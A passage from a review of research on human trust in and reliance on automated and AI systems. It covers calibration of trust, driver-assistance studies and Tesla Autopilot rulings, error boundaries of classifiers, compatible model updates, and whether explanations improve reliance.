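Lee and See's 2004 review combined this research with studies of trust between people. They argued that people fall back on trust when they cannot fully understand a machine, either because it is too complex or because something unforeseen has happened. Much of the earlier literature had used "trust" for a belief, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of relying on somebody. Lee and See treated these as stages in a sequence. A person's beliefs about a machine produce an attitude of trust, the attitude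 contributes to an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

Lee and See also sorted the information that trust depends on into performance, process and purpose, which correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in a well-known theory of trust between people. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that Lee and See replaced benevolence with the designers' intention because a machine cannot wish anyone well.

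| Basis of trust | What the person knows | Counterpart in a person | Example for an automatic pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, and how well it has done it | Ability | It has kept the flow steady for a month |
| Process | How the machine works, and whether that suits the situation | Integrity | It matches the incoming flow, which it can measure |
| Purpose | Why its designers made it, and for what use | Benevolence | Its designers meant it for normal running, not for start-up |

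People can infer one basis for trust from another. Someone who knows what the pump is for, or has watched it run, can guess how it works. Trust that rests on several bases tends to be sturdier than trust that rests only on a good record, which a single failure can undermine. Trust falls when the bases conflict, as when a machine does not behave as described.

Lee and See thought that people turn this information into trust by three routes. On the analytic route, they use a mental model of the system's functions to weigh the evidence and estimate what is likely to happen. This takes effort, and even experts seldom do it in full. On the analogical route, people judge a machine by its category, its reputation or a rule. They trust an engineer they have never met because engineers have a certain training, and they may trust a new autopilot because of the firm that made it. In one experiment,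 false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

On the affective route, trust comes from feeling. A worker whose plant had moved its controls to computers told the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes," and felt uncomfortable away from its sights and smells. Lee and See believed that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings. Their strongest experimental support came from a gambling task, in which healthy people showed bodily signs of unease and began to avoid the risky choices before they could identify them as risky. This result shows that feelings can guide decisions, but it is indirect evidence about automation. The pasteurising experiments relied on ratings, which could not separate an operator's feelings from their judgement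 of the pump.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judged trust by how well it matches what the machine can do. Calibration is the overall match. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or to its capability at a particular time or in a particular situation (temporal specificity).

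Suppose a controller works correctly 95% of the time in steady running and 55% of the time during start-up, and spends half its time in each. Suppose also operators can express their trust on the same scale.

| Operator | Trust in steady running | Trust during start-up | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 75 | Correct on average, but with no temporal specificity |
| Ben | 77 | 73 | Notices the difference but barely adjusts, so resolution is poor |
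| Carla | 100 | 60 | Slight overtrust throughout, but good resolution |

Ana has the best average calibration but would probably be the most dangerous person to leave in charge of a start-up. Carla trusts the controller a little too much in both situations, but she knows when to watch it. A designer who tried only to match average trust to average reliability would correct the wrong operator.

The table also assumes that trust and reliability are measured on the same scale, which real questionnaires don't ensure. An operator who rates trust at seven out of ten is not necessarily predicting that the machine will work 70% of the time. Trust also may not change smoothly with reliability. Several studies found that it drops sharply below some level of reliability, but their estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%.

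### What this changes in Norman's account

In Norman's account, users learn about a device from its system image, form a mental model of it and use that model to choose their actions. Lee and See keep most of this, including the influence of displays on beliefs and the usefulness of understanding how a machine works. But they place that understanding mainly under process, one of their three bases of trust, and people can do without much of it if they know the machine's record or purpose. Trust then comes between people's beliefs and their actions, as do self-confidence, workload and risk, so a better mental model may leave reliance unchanged.

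Norman had noticed something similar in users' distrust of calculators, and he had written that a mental model includes a sense of how reliable its parts are. He treated the distrust mostly as a consequence of users not knowing what the keys did. Lee and See made trust a subject in its own right. Norman wanted a user's model to be good enough to predict the device and recover from trouble, whereas Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what the machine can do, which requires the designer to show how well it works and where it fails. For an autopilot or an alarm, unlike a refrigerator's controls, how often the device is right may matter more than how it works.

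Their account leaves some doubt about how trust relates to the mental model a person already has. Trust could substitute for a mental model, as Lee and See suggest when they write that trust replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. McGrath and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that when people have little hope of understanding how a system reached a recommendation, their trust often guides whether they use it. Muir and Moray's operators, whose trust apparently began with faith, fit this reading, but Jieun Lee could not replicate that result, which weakens the example.

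Trust could instead result from a mental model. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), Muir held that trust begins with an accurate model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. Zahedi and colleagues later based a formal theory of trust on mental models. Operators in John Lee's plant stopped losing trust once they understood a continuing fault, and in other work people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These findings support the idea, but operators who understood a fault could also run the plant better, so the improved results may have been the reason for their trust. The understanding also need not be accurate. Among Jieun Lee's engineering students, faith became the best predictor of trust when they reported understanding all the subsystems. Jieun Lee suggests that a feeling of understanding may lead people to trust a machine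 in situations they haven't seen.

Trust could also be a summary of a mental model. Lee and See treat an attitude as an overall evaluation of beliefs, and the trust equation reduces the whole history of earlier runs to a single number, T(t−1). Such a summary saves the operator from remembering every run but discards detail. For example, you can't tell from a trust rating of 6 in which conditions the pump fails. The boiler worker's unease is hard to explain on this reading, because it came from losing familiar sights and smells and not obviously from any belief about how well the plant ran.

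The three readings conflict less if one separates the two kinds of mental model in Kieras and Bovair's experiments. Trust can substitute for a structural model, because an operator can rely on a controller's record without knowing what is inside it. It substitutes less easily for a functional model. Beliefs about the record are already beliefs about how the machine behaves, and an experienced operator's trust is mostly a summary of them. That summary is least useful in situations the record does not cover. The autopilot's ordinary performance gave the China Airlines captain no reason to doubt it. To see that he should not rely on it with an engine out, he had to remember that it could not move the rudder.

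### Why asking about trust is not enough

Many studies measure trust with questionnaires, and a high score is easy to mistake for good reliance. Suppose an AI system advises people on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Anyone who rejects its advice on a question gives the opposite answer.

| Person | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Final answers correct |
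|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Ella | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Finn | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Dev knows exactly which of the system's answers to reject, while Ella does no better than if she had picked 20 at random. Both accept its advice 80 times and might give it eight out of ten for trust, so their trust looks perfectly calibrated. Finn accepts every answer, including the wrong ones, and still does better than Ella. To tell these people apart, a researcher has to record whether the advice was correct in each case and what the person did with it. Ella lacks Dev's knowledge of the system's error boundary, a term from later research for the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

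In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis searched for experiments that measure appropriate reliance. They narrowed 729 search results from two databases to 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Many of the excluded studies had recorded only overall accuracy, how often people agreed with the AI or how often they switched to its answer. Agreement is ambiguous because a person may have reached the same answer alone. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore had people give their own answer, see the advice and then decide again. The 22 studies defined appropriate reliance differently, and Raees and Papangelis sorted them into three views of it.

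Well-calibrated trust may not improve results, even when researchers measure calibration well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites several experiments in which calibrated trust was not enough to improve performance. If a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong helps little, because the person has no better answer. People can also sensibly rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important. Counting correct and incorrect decisions on that one task would miss this benefit.

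The 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review do not show that changing what people see reliably improves their reliance. Seven reported that interventions such as explanations of the AI's advice had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect, and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, whereas the operators in the pasteurising experiments had many runs in which to learn how a controller behaved.

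## What drivers expect of assisted driving systems, since 2010

People can buy a car that steers itself on the motorway and drive it without reading the manual, whereas many airline pilots return to a simulator every six months. Researchers can therefore recruit drivers who have never used a system, decide what to tell them about it, and track their beliefs and trust from the first drive. Much of this work used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

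### Three descriptions of one cruise control

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave three groups of drivers different descriptions of the same system. They chose 51 people from 396 applicants, according to a companion paper, *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control*, and matched them into groups of 17. One group read a correct description that covered the system's problems, another read an idealised one that omitted them, and the third read an over-critical one that added problems that never occurred.

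Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks, with an identical cruise control. The researchers used questionnaires to track what the drivers believed about the system, how much they trusted it and how far they accepted it. They also gave the drivers a visual task to do while driving. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, explains that drivers who expect trouble should do less of this task, so their pace on it indicates what they expect without their being asked.

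| Description | Beliefs about the system | Trust and acceptance | Side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate from the start | Rose steadily | Drivers slowed down when a situation arose that the system might not handle |
| Idealised | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers slowed down only after they had met the problem once |
| Over-critical | Moved towards the correct group's | Started lower, then rose steadily | By the second drive, drivers were less wary of the imaginary problems |

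Experience corrected mistaken beliefs in both directions, but it did not restore trust. The correct and idealised groups experienced the same failures, but only the idealised group, which had not expected them, lost trust. A manufacturer that leaves the problems out of its description therefore gains a little trust at first but loses more later.

The result is also some evidence that trust is more than a summary of a person's mental model, because the two groups' trust moved apart while their beliefs were converging. Perhaps the idealised group had also learned that the description was unreliable and wondered what else it left out. But with 17 people in each group and a questionnaire to measure beliefs, the researchers could have missed differences in belief that would explain the gap in trust.

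### Limits that drivers never meet

Beggiato, Krems and two colleagues then took the research onto real roads. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, they had 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drive the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. For example, a task that takes 100 seconds on the first drive and 80 on the second would take 64 on the fourth. Most of the change came early, and all three measures had settled after the fifth drive, or 185 km and three and a half hours of driving.

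These drivers had read about the system's limits, but the limits they never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. Imaginary problems had dropped out in the same way in the simulator, which made the mental models more accurate, but the limits on the road were real, so forgetting them made the models less accurate. Drivers can't tell these cases apart from experience alone, because they may never encounter the problem they were warned about, whether it is imaginary or just rare.

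Suppose the cruise control fails to recognise a stopped vehicle once in every 2,000 km on average. About 91% of drivers would drive their first 185 km, and settle on an opinion of the system, without encountering the problem. Beggiato's thesis recommends periodically reminding drivers of such limits on the car's display. That seems sensible, although neither study tested it, and drivers may learn to ignore reminders about a problem they have never encountered.

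### Watching the road and still not braking

A team mostly from Volvo tested whether drivers who know about a system's limit will act on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people spent half an hour supervising a car that seemed to drive itself faultlessly behind another car, but was actually controlled by a safety driver in the back seat.

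*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres ahead. At 70 km/h, drivers had roughly three seconds to respond. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told all 76 drivers beforehand that they must supervise the car and step in when necessary, and had mentioned objects in the lane as an example. Sixty drivers had learned this in classroom training and the others from written instructions.

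Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the others. Reminders to look ahead generally kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 70% of those who crashed had still been relatively inattentive to the road during the preceding half hour.

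In Norman's terms, the researchers taught drivers an accurate conceptual model, C(t), but at the critical moment many acted on a different mental model, M(t). Half an hour of faultless driving had probably shaped their expectations more than the classroom teaching had. The experiment shows that drivers can be given a correct description of a system and still expect the wrong thing from it. It doesn't show that drivers who fully expected to have to brake would have failed to.

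Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers who reported high trust crashed. This is weaker evidence about trust than it looks, because the drivers were asked after the event how far they had trusted the car to handle that specific situation. A high rating may reflect little more than their expectation that the car would brake.

Other researchers have found that a better mental model does help. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that users' mental models affected how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust did not. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, researchers trained 78 drivers to have either a strong or a weak model of adaptive cruise control. A modest amount of information about what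 the system does and where it fails produced large differences in how they performed in a simulator. These results are compatible with the Volvo experiments, because all 76 of Volvo's drivers had received instruction and nobody knows how many more would have crashed without it.

### The name on the car

By 2013, Norman was counting advertisements and salespeople as part of the system image. A product's name is part of it too, and may be the first thing a buyer learns about the system. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. It asked about five systems by name, without mentioning their makers. All five could steer and control speed but needed the driver's constant attention. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each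 of the other names, the figure was at most 33%. Some drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey measured the name's reputation as well as its literal meaning.

Even users of such systems seem to overestimate them, according to a later IIHS study that The Autopian describes in *The Reported Criminal Probe Against Tesla's Self-Driving Claims Is Really A Critique Of Level 2 Semi-Autonomy Entirely*. In that 2022 survey, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The name can hardly explain the Super Cruise figure. That system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and they may have inferred from this that the car can drive itself.

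The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, put most of the blame on the design of the car. In April 2024 it closed a nearly three-year investigation of Autopilot that covered 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). NHTSA identified at least 13 crashes involving deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla's checks that drivers were paying attention were too weak for the amount of freedom Autopilot gave them. Tesla had already issued a recall to improve the warnings, and NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

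In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it avoided the suspension because by February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

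Tesla also went to court to overturn the ruling. According to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the company argued that nobody could buy or use either system without being told repeatedly that the car was not autonomous, and that the department had called no consumers as witnesses. The complaint about witnesses has some force, since a name can be judged misleading from its wording alone, without anyone measuring what buyers believe. The argument about warnings is less convincing after the Volvo experiments, in which drivers who had taken a class on the system's limits still expected the car to brake.

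In October 2026, while seeking approval in Europe, Tesla began calling its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The two names now give European and American drivers different ideas of what they are buying, although the version Dutch regulators approved in April is also more restrictive than the American one.

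Courts have had to decide how far a carmaker is responsible for a driver's false beliefs about its system. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million in damages. In July 2026, while Tesla's appeal was before a federal court, three state attorneys general asked the court to overturn or reduce the award, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

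Tesla settled another case in September 2026, over a 2023 crash in California in which a driver's car hit a fire engine. The lawsuit claimed that advertising had led him to think the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the judge had called the name "plausibly misleading". Because the case settled, no jury decided which part of the system image had shaped the driver's beliefs.

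The same difficulty has, for now, kept thousands of California buyers from suing Tesla together over its claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before the purchase, as Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Norman's scheme has a single system image between designer and user, but the judges saw no proof that all these buyers had seen the same one. The ruling did not address whether Tesla's claim was false, and the case continues.

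### Norman on half-automated cars

Norman worried about cars before most of these systems existed. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column for the magazine *Interactions*, he recalled visiting a car company's laboratory in Japan and finding that adaptive cruise control, lane control and automatic toll payment were all on sale or nearly so. He pointed out to the researchers there that the three together would train drivers to be inattentive. They were surprised, because they had never considered the systems in combination.

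Norman made the full argument in a 2014 talk, *The Human Side of Automation*. He favoured fully automated cars but thought the stage before them was dangerous, much as he had argued about "intermediate" automation in aircraft. Drivers with little to do monitor poorly, as Bainbridge had said of plant operators, and they also have less time to recover than pilots. An airline crew at cruising height may have minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while a driver has a second or two, and a car at 60 mph covers about 90 feet per second. Norman concluded that drivers would be unable to take over when the law required them to.

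This goes too far, since 55 of Volvo's 76 drivers avoided the object with about three seconds to spare. Still, more than a quarter failed to avoid it after only half an hour of automation, and an owner may have used automation for months.

Norman's remedy was for the driver to collaborate with the car instead of supervising it. The driver would keep making the larger decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, and the car would carry them out precisely. The car would also warn the driver when it was nearing the limits of its ability, perhaps by vibrating the wheel or seat. That would help with limits the car can detect, but in the case of Volvo's drivers, the car had supposedly not recognised the object at all and so could not warn them.

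Norman also expected partial automation to reduce the number of accidents, but thought the remaining ones would tend to be worse. Accident records show fewer crashes with some kinds of driver assistance. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without them. Nobody has to supervise emergency braking, because the driver still drives and the system acts only when the driver has failed to. Norman objected instead to systems in which the car drives and the person has to catch its mistakes.

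Partial automation has a less impressive record. In 2024 IIHS and an affiliated institute examined crash and insurance data for Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that it prevents crashes, though this does not mean that it causes them. NHTSA's count of 13 fatal crashes can't settle the question either, because it leaves out how far people drove with the system on and how many crashes the system prevented.

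Comparing crashes per mile is better, but it can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads, whether or not the system is on. If motorways account for nine-tenths of the miles driven with the system and a third of the miles driven without it, the crash rate would be 1.2 per million miles with the system and 2.3 without it. The system would appear to cut the risk by about half even though it had prevented no crashes.

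## Users' models of machine-learning systems, from 2012

Unlike Norman's refrigerator, some music recommenders learn from their listeners. The designers of such a program know how it learns, but they can't predict exactly what it will play for someone until that person has trained it. If it then plays the wrong songs, only the listener can correct it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) asked in *Tell Me More?* how much a listener has to know about the program to correct it well.

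AuPair, an internet radio service built for the study, had a library of more than 36,000 songs. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with one (too mellow, for example) or setting general rules, such as never playing anything from the 1980s. Sixty-two people used AuPair for five days, and only one of them knew any computer science.

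Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. The researchers randomly chose 30 people to have another 15 minutes on how the program worked, which added a structural model to their functional model of how to use it. This group learned where the program got its descriptions of artists, how it measured features such as tempo, and how it decided that two artists were similar. The program compared the words that people used about each artist and gave more weight to unusual ones. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

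To measure understanding, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions about how to reach a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Each answer was worth one to four points, depending on how many options the person felt able to rule out. Participants gained those points for a right answer and lost them for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a wrong guess. Totals could range from −24 to +24.

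The people who took the extra lesson scored higher than the others immediately afterwards and again five days later. Using the radio for those five days did not significantly change either group's average score, but the untaught group grew more confident. On the first day they rated their certainty about how the program worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the taught group. By the last day the ratings were almost equal, at 5.25 and 5.3, although the untaught group still understood less.

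The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with the music than the other group (p = 0.129), and final scores did not predict satisfaction either. Improvement during the five days predicted it weakly, accounting for 6% of the variation and falling just short of significance (p = 0.053). People whose scores improved most also found adjusting the station more worthwhile and spent less time on it. The paper's abstract describes these people as significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction, which is a generous reading of these figures.

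It is also unclear whether better understanding helped people adjust their stations or adjusting them taught people how the program worked. Kulesza and colleagues preferred the first explanation because improvement was associated with more frequent adjustments only in the taught group. But with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that understanding gave people a sense of control consists mainly of their comments. One of the people with the largest gains in score liked "having more control to shape the station". The person with the largest drop complained that the program kept playing bad music whatever the settings. Some of the dissatisfaction may have been unrelated to understanding, because AuPair had songs by about 5,300 artists when the commercial service Pandora had more than 80,000. The lesson did no visible harm, and the taught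 group did not find the program more mentally demanding. In a later experiment, *From Use to Oversight*, however, people who learned how an AI writing assistant worked understood it better but left more grammatical errors in their letters.

### A mental model with two values

AuPair's listeners could change what the program did, but a doctor advised by a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can usually only decide each time whether to accept the advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed a much narrower mental model for this situation. They cited Norman for the idea that people form a mental model of any system they use, but they focused on the user's beliefs about when the system errs, not how it works.

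If x is a case and h(x) is the AI's recommendation, the error boundary is a function f that has the value T (true) when h(x) is correct and F (false) when it is wrong. The user's mental model is another function:

m: x → {T, F}

Here T means that the user trusts the AI to get the case right. The user relies on the AI appropriately when m matches f, over-relies when only m is T, and under-relies when only f is T. This is what Lee and See called resolution, applied to single cases.

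The error boundary differs from the classifier's decision boundary, which separates the cases it puts in one category from those it puts in another. If a classifier predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, its decision boundary separates the patients it expects to return from the rest. Its error boundary might mark off older patients with high blood pressure, because its predictions for them are wrong.

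Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that m is a simplification. A fuller model could give a probability instead of T or F and account for the AI's confidence. The user and the AI may also see different facts. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their pills, while the AI has the latest test results. Two patients may then look identical to the doctor although the AI gets one right and the other wrong.

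Compared with Norman's account, this one depends less on the user's understanding and more on their experience. A refrigerator's designers could have labelled its controls correctly, but a classifier's developers may not know its error boundary until they test it. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* supports this shift. It found that players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities, and concluded that understanding the underlying technology is not enough without studying how the AI behaves.

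### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues tested what sort of error boundary people can learn by paying online workers to play a game set on an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes went past, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

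If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as a player who always presses the button. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. They couldn't learn to spot defective objects themselves, because the researchers had assigned the defects at random.

Marvin failed on small circles, and one player learned this gradually. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its labels for small blue ones. After several more losses, the player learned to override those too, but then made a mistake on another small red circle. The player then seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant, and made no more mistakes.

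Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". Players earned less when the objects had more visible features, presumably because there were more possible rules to consider.

The researchers then made Marvin's errors less consistent:

| How often Marvin failed on objects that fitted the rule | How often it failed on other objects | What happened to players' choices |
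|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | Improved until nearly everyone chose correctly |
| 85% of the time | Never | Improved, but with more difficulty |
| 70% of the time | Never | Improved, but players often distrusted Marvin when it was right |
| 85% of the time | 15% of the time | Barely improved, with about half choosing correctly |

The last row is discouraging because real classifiers probably resemble it most. Bansal and colleagues gave several reasons why real errors look random to users: the classifier may lack relevant information, the user may not see what the classifier sees, and the outcome may depend partly on luck.

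The game's results probably overstate how well people learn, because the researchers discarded the bottom quarter of scores to remove players who weren't trying, and some of those players may have tried hard and failed. Each version of the game had only 25 players before this cut. Still, the comparison between versions supports the paper's practical advice that a developer choosing between two equally accurate classifiers should take the one with simpler and more consistent errors. The paper adds that a slightly less accurate classifier may sometimes be the better choice.

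### How a better AI can make its user worse

An accurate mental model can become outdated as soon as the developer updates the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagined a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate classifier is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor has no way of knowing this and continues to trust the classifier for those patients.

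A hypothetical example shows how much knowing an AI's error boundary can matter. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is right on 80. The user, working alone, is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right on that case. A user who always follows the AI gets 80 right. A user who knows the error boundary can tell which cases the AI gets wrong, so they follow it on the other 80 and work alone on those 20, getting 14 of them right, for a total of 94.

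The developer then releases an update that is right on all 20 cases the old version got wrong but on only 70 of the 80 it got right, for a total of 90. A user with the old habits follows the update on those 80 cases and gets 70 right, and works alone on the other 20 and gets 14 right, for a total of 84.

| What the user does | Old AI, right on 80 | Update with 10 new errors, right on 90 | Update with no new errors, right on 90 |
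|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Keeps to the old error boundary | 94 | 84 | 94 |
| Knows the current error boundary | 94 | 97 | 97 |

The AI now gets ten more cases right, but the careful user gets ten fewer right and does worse than someone who accepts everything without thinking. The careful user could reach 97 by learning the new error boundary, but would have to make some mistakes to discover that it had moved. If the update introduces no new errors, the old habits remain safe, though the user gains nothing until they notice the improvement.

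Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score, the fraction of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = (number of cases both versions get right) ÷ (number of cases the old version gets right)

In the example, C is 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 1 means the update makes no new errors, so it can't mislead any user, whatever they believed about the old version. An update with a lower score doesn't necessarily harm a particular user, because its new errors may be in cases where that user never trusted the AI.

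The researchers tested the idea by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some players, the update only removed errors, so if Marvin had failed on every blue square, it might now fail only on the small ones. These players earned more than they would have without an update, while players whose update introduced new errors earned less.

### Retraining without new errors

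Ordinary retraining does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers and small neural networks on 200 examples, and new versions on 5,000. They compared the old and new versions at predicting whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default on a loan or a patient would die in hospital. The new version performed better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

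The lowest score came from logistic regression on hospital deaths, where the new classifier failed on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. That is surprisingly high. If the new classifier was right on 70% of all cases, for example, the old one was right on at most half. The published table uses a different measure of performance, so it can't confirm this. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most updates, and a routine update would probably disrupt fewer of the habits users had formed.

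Their remedy was to change what the training penalises. A classifier learns by reducing a loss, L, which is a penalty for putting too little confidence in the right answer. The researchers added a second penalty:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

D, which they called dissonance, is the same penalty applied only to examples that the old version got right. The developer chooses λ_c, and setting it to 1 doubles the penalty for a mistake on one of those examples. At first, raising λ_c made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but getting close to full compatibility reduced performance more. Two other penalties, which pushed the new classifier to imitate the old one's confidence, worked less well, partly because the old classifier was a poor model to imitate.

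Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, went further and trained classifiers for the result of the whole team. They assumed a rational user who accepts a recommendation when the AI's stated confidence is at least

c = a − λ/(1 + β)

where a is the user's own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task oneself and β is the penalty for a mistake, on a scale where a correct decision earns 1. For a user who is always right, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below it the user does the work anyway, so any accuracy the AI has there is wasted, and it would be better to improve the AI on cases where the user will follow it.

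This is a good argument, but the results were mixed. The new classifiers usually did better on expected utility, which depends on the AI's confidence in the right answer. They did worse on the rewards the decisions would actually have earned, on all four real datasets and with both kinds of classifier. The users were also simulated. So the paper gives a reason why the most accurate AI may not be the best adviser, but not yet a dependable way to build a better one.

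### What explanations added

A developer can have the AI explain each recommendation, rather than leave users to discover the error boundary by trial and error, in the hope that bad advice will come with an unconvincing explanation. Several studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. In one of the earlier studies, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%.

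They therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In two, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some of the 1,626 participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's classification of a review or gave a short written argument for its answer to a logic question.

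On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. None of the explanations was significantly better than confidence alone on any of the tasks, even when a researcher had written or chosen them by hand. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

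The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

Confidence likely accounted for so much of the effect because it bears directly on m. The researchers had adjusted the percentages to match how often the AI was right, so users could take a low one as a sign that the case might lie on the wrong side of the error boundary. Highlighted words show why the AI chose its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

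They also tried an explanation that gave reasons for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly; someone who rejects bad advice still has to find the right answer.

### Faults that the researchers planted

Explanations did better in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a study from an explainable AI (XAI) programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. People played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II, defending a base with two groups of marines, one of which they could hand to an AI. The researchers had deliberately given the AI faults that made it do badly in about a third of the attacks. One version stopped shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an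 odd number of marines.

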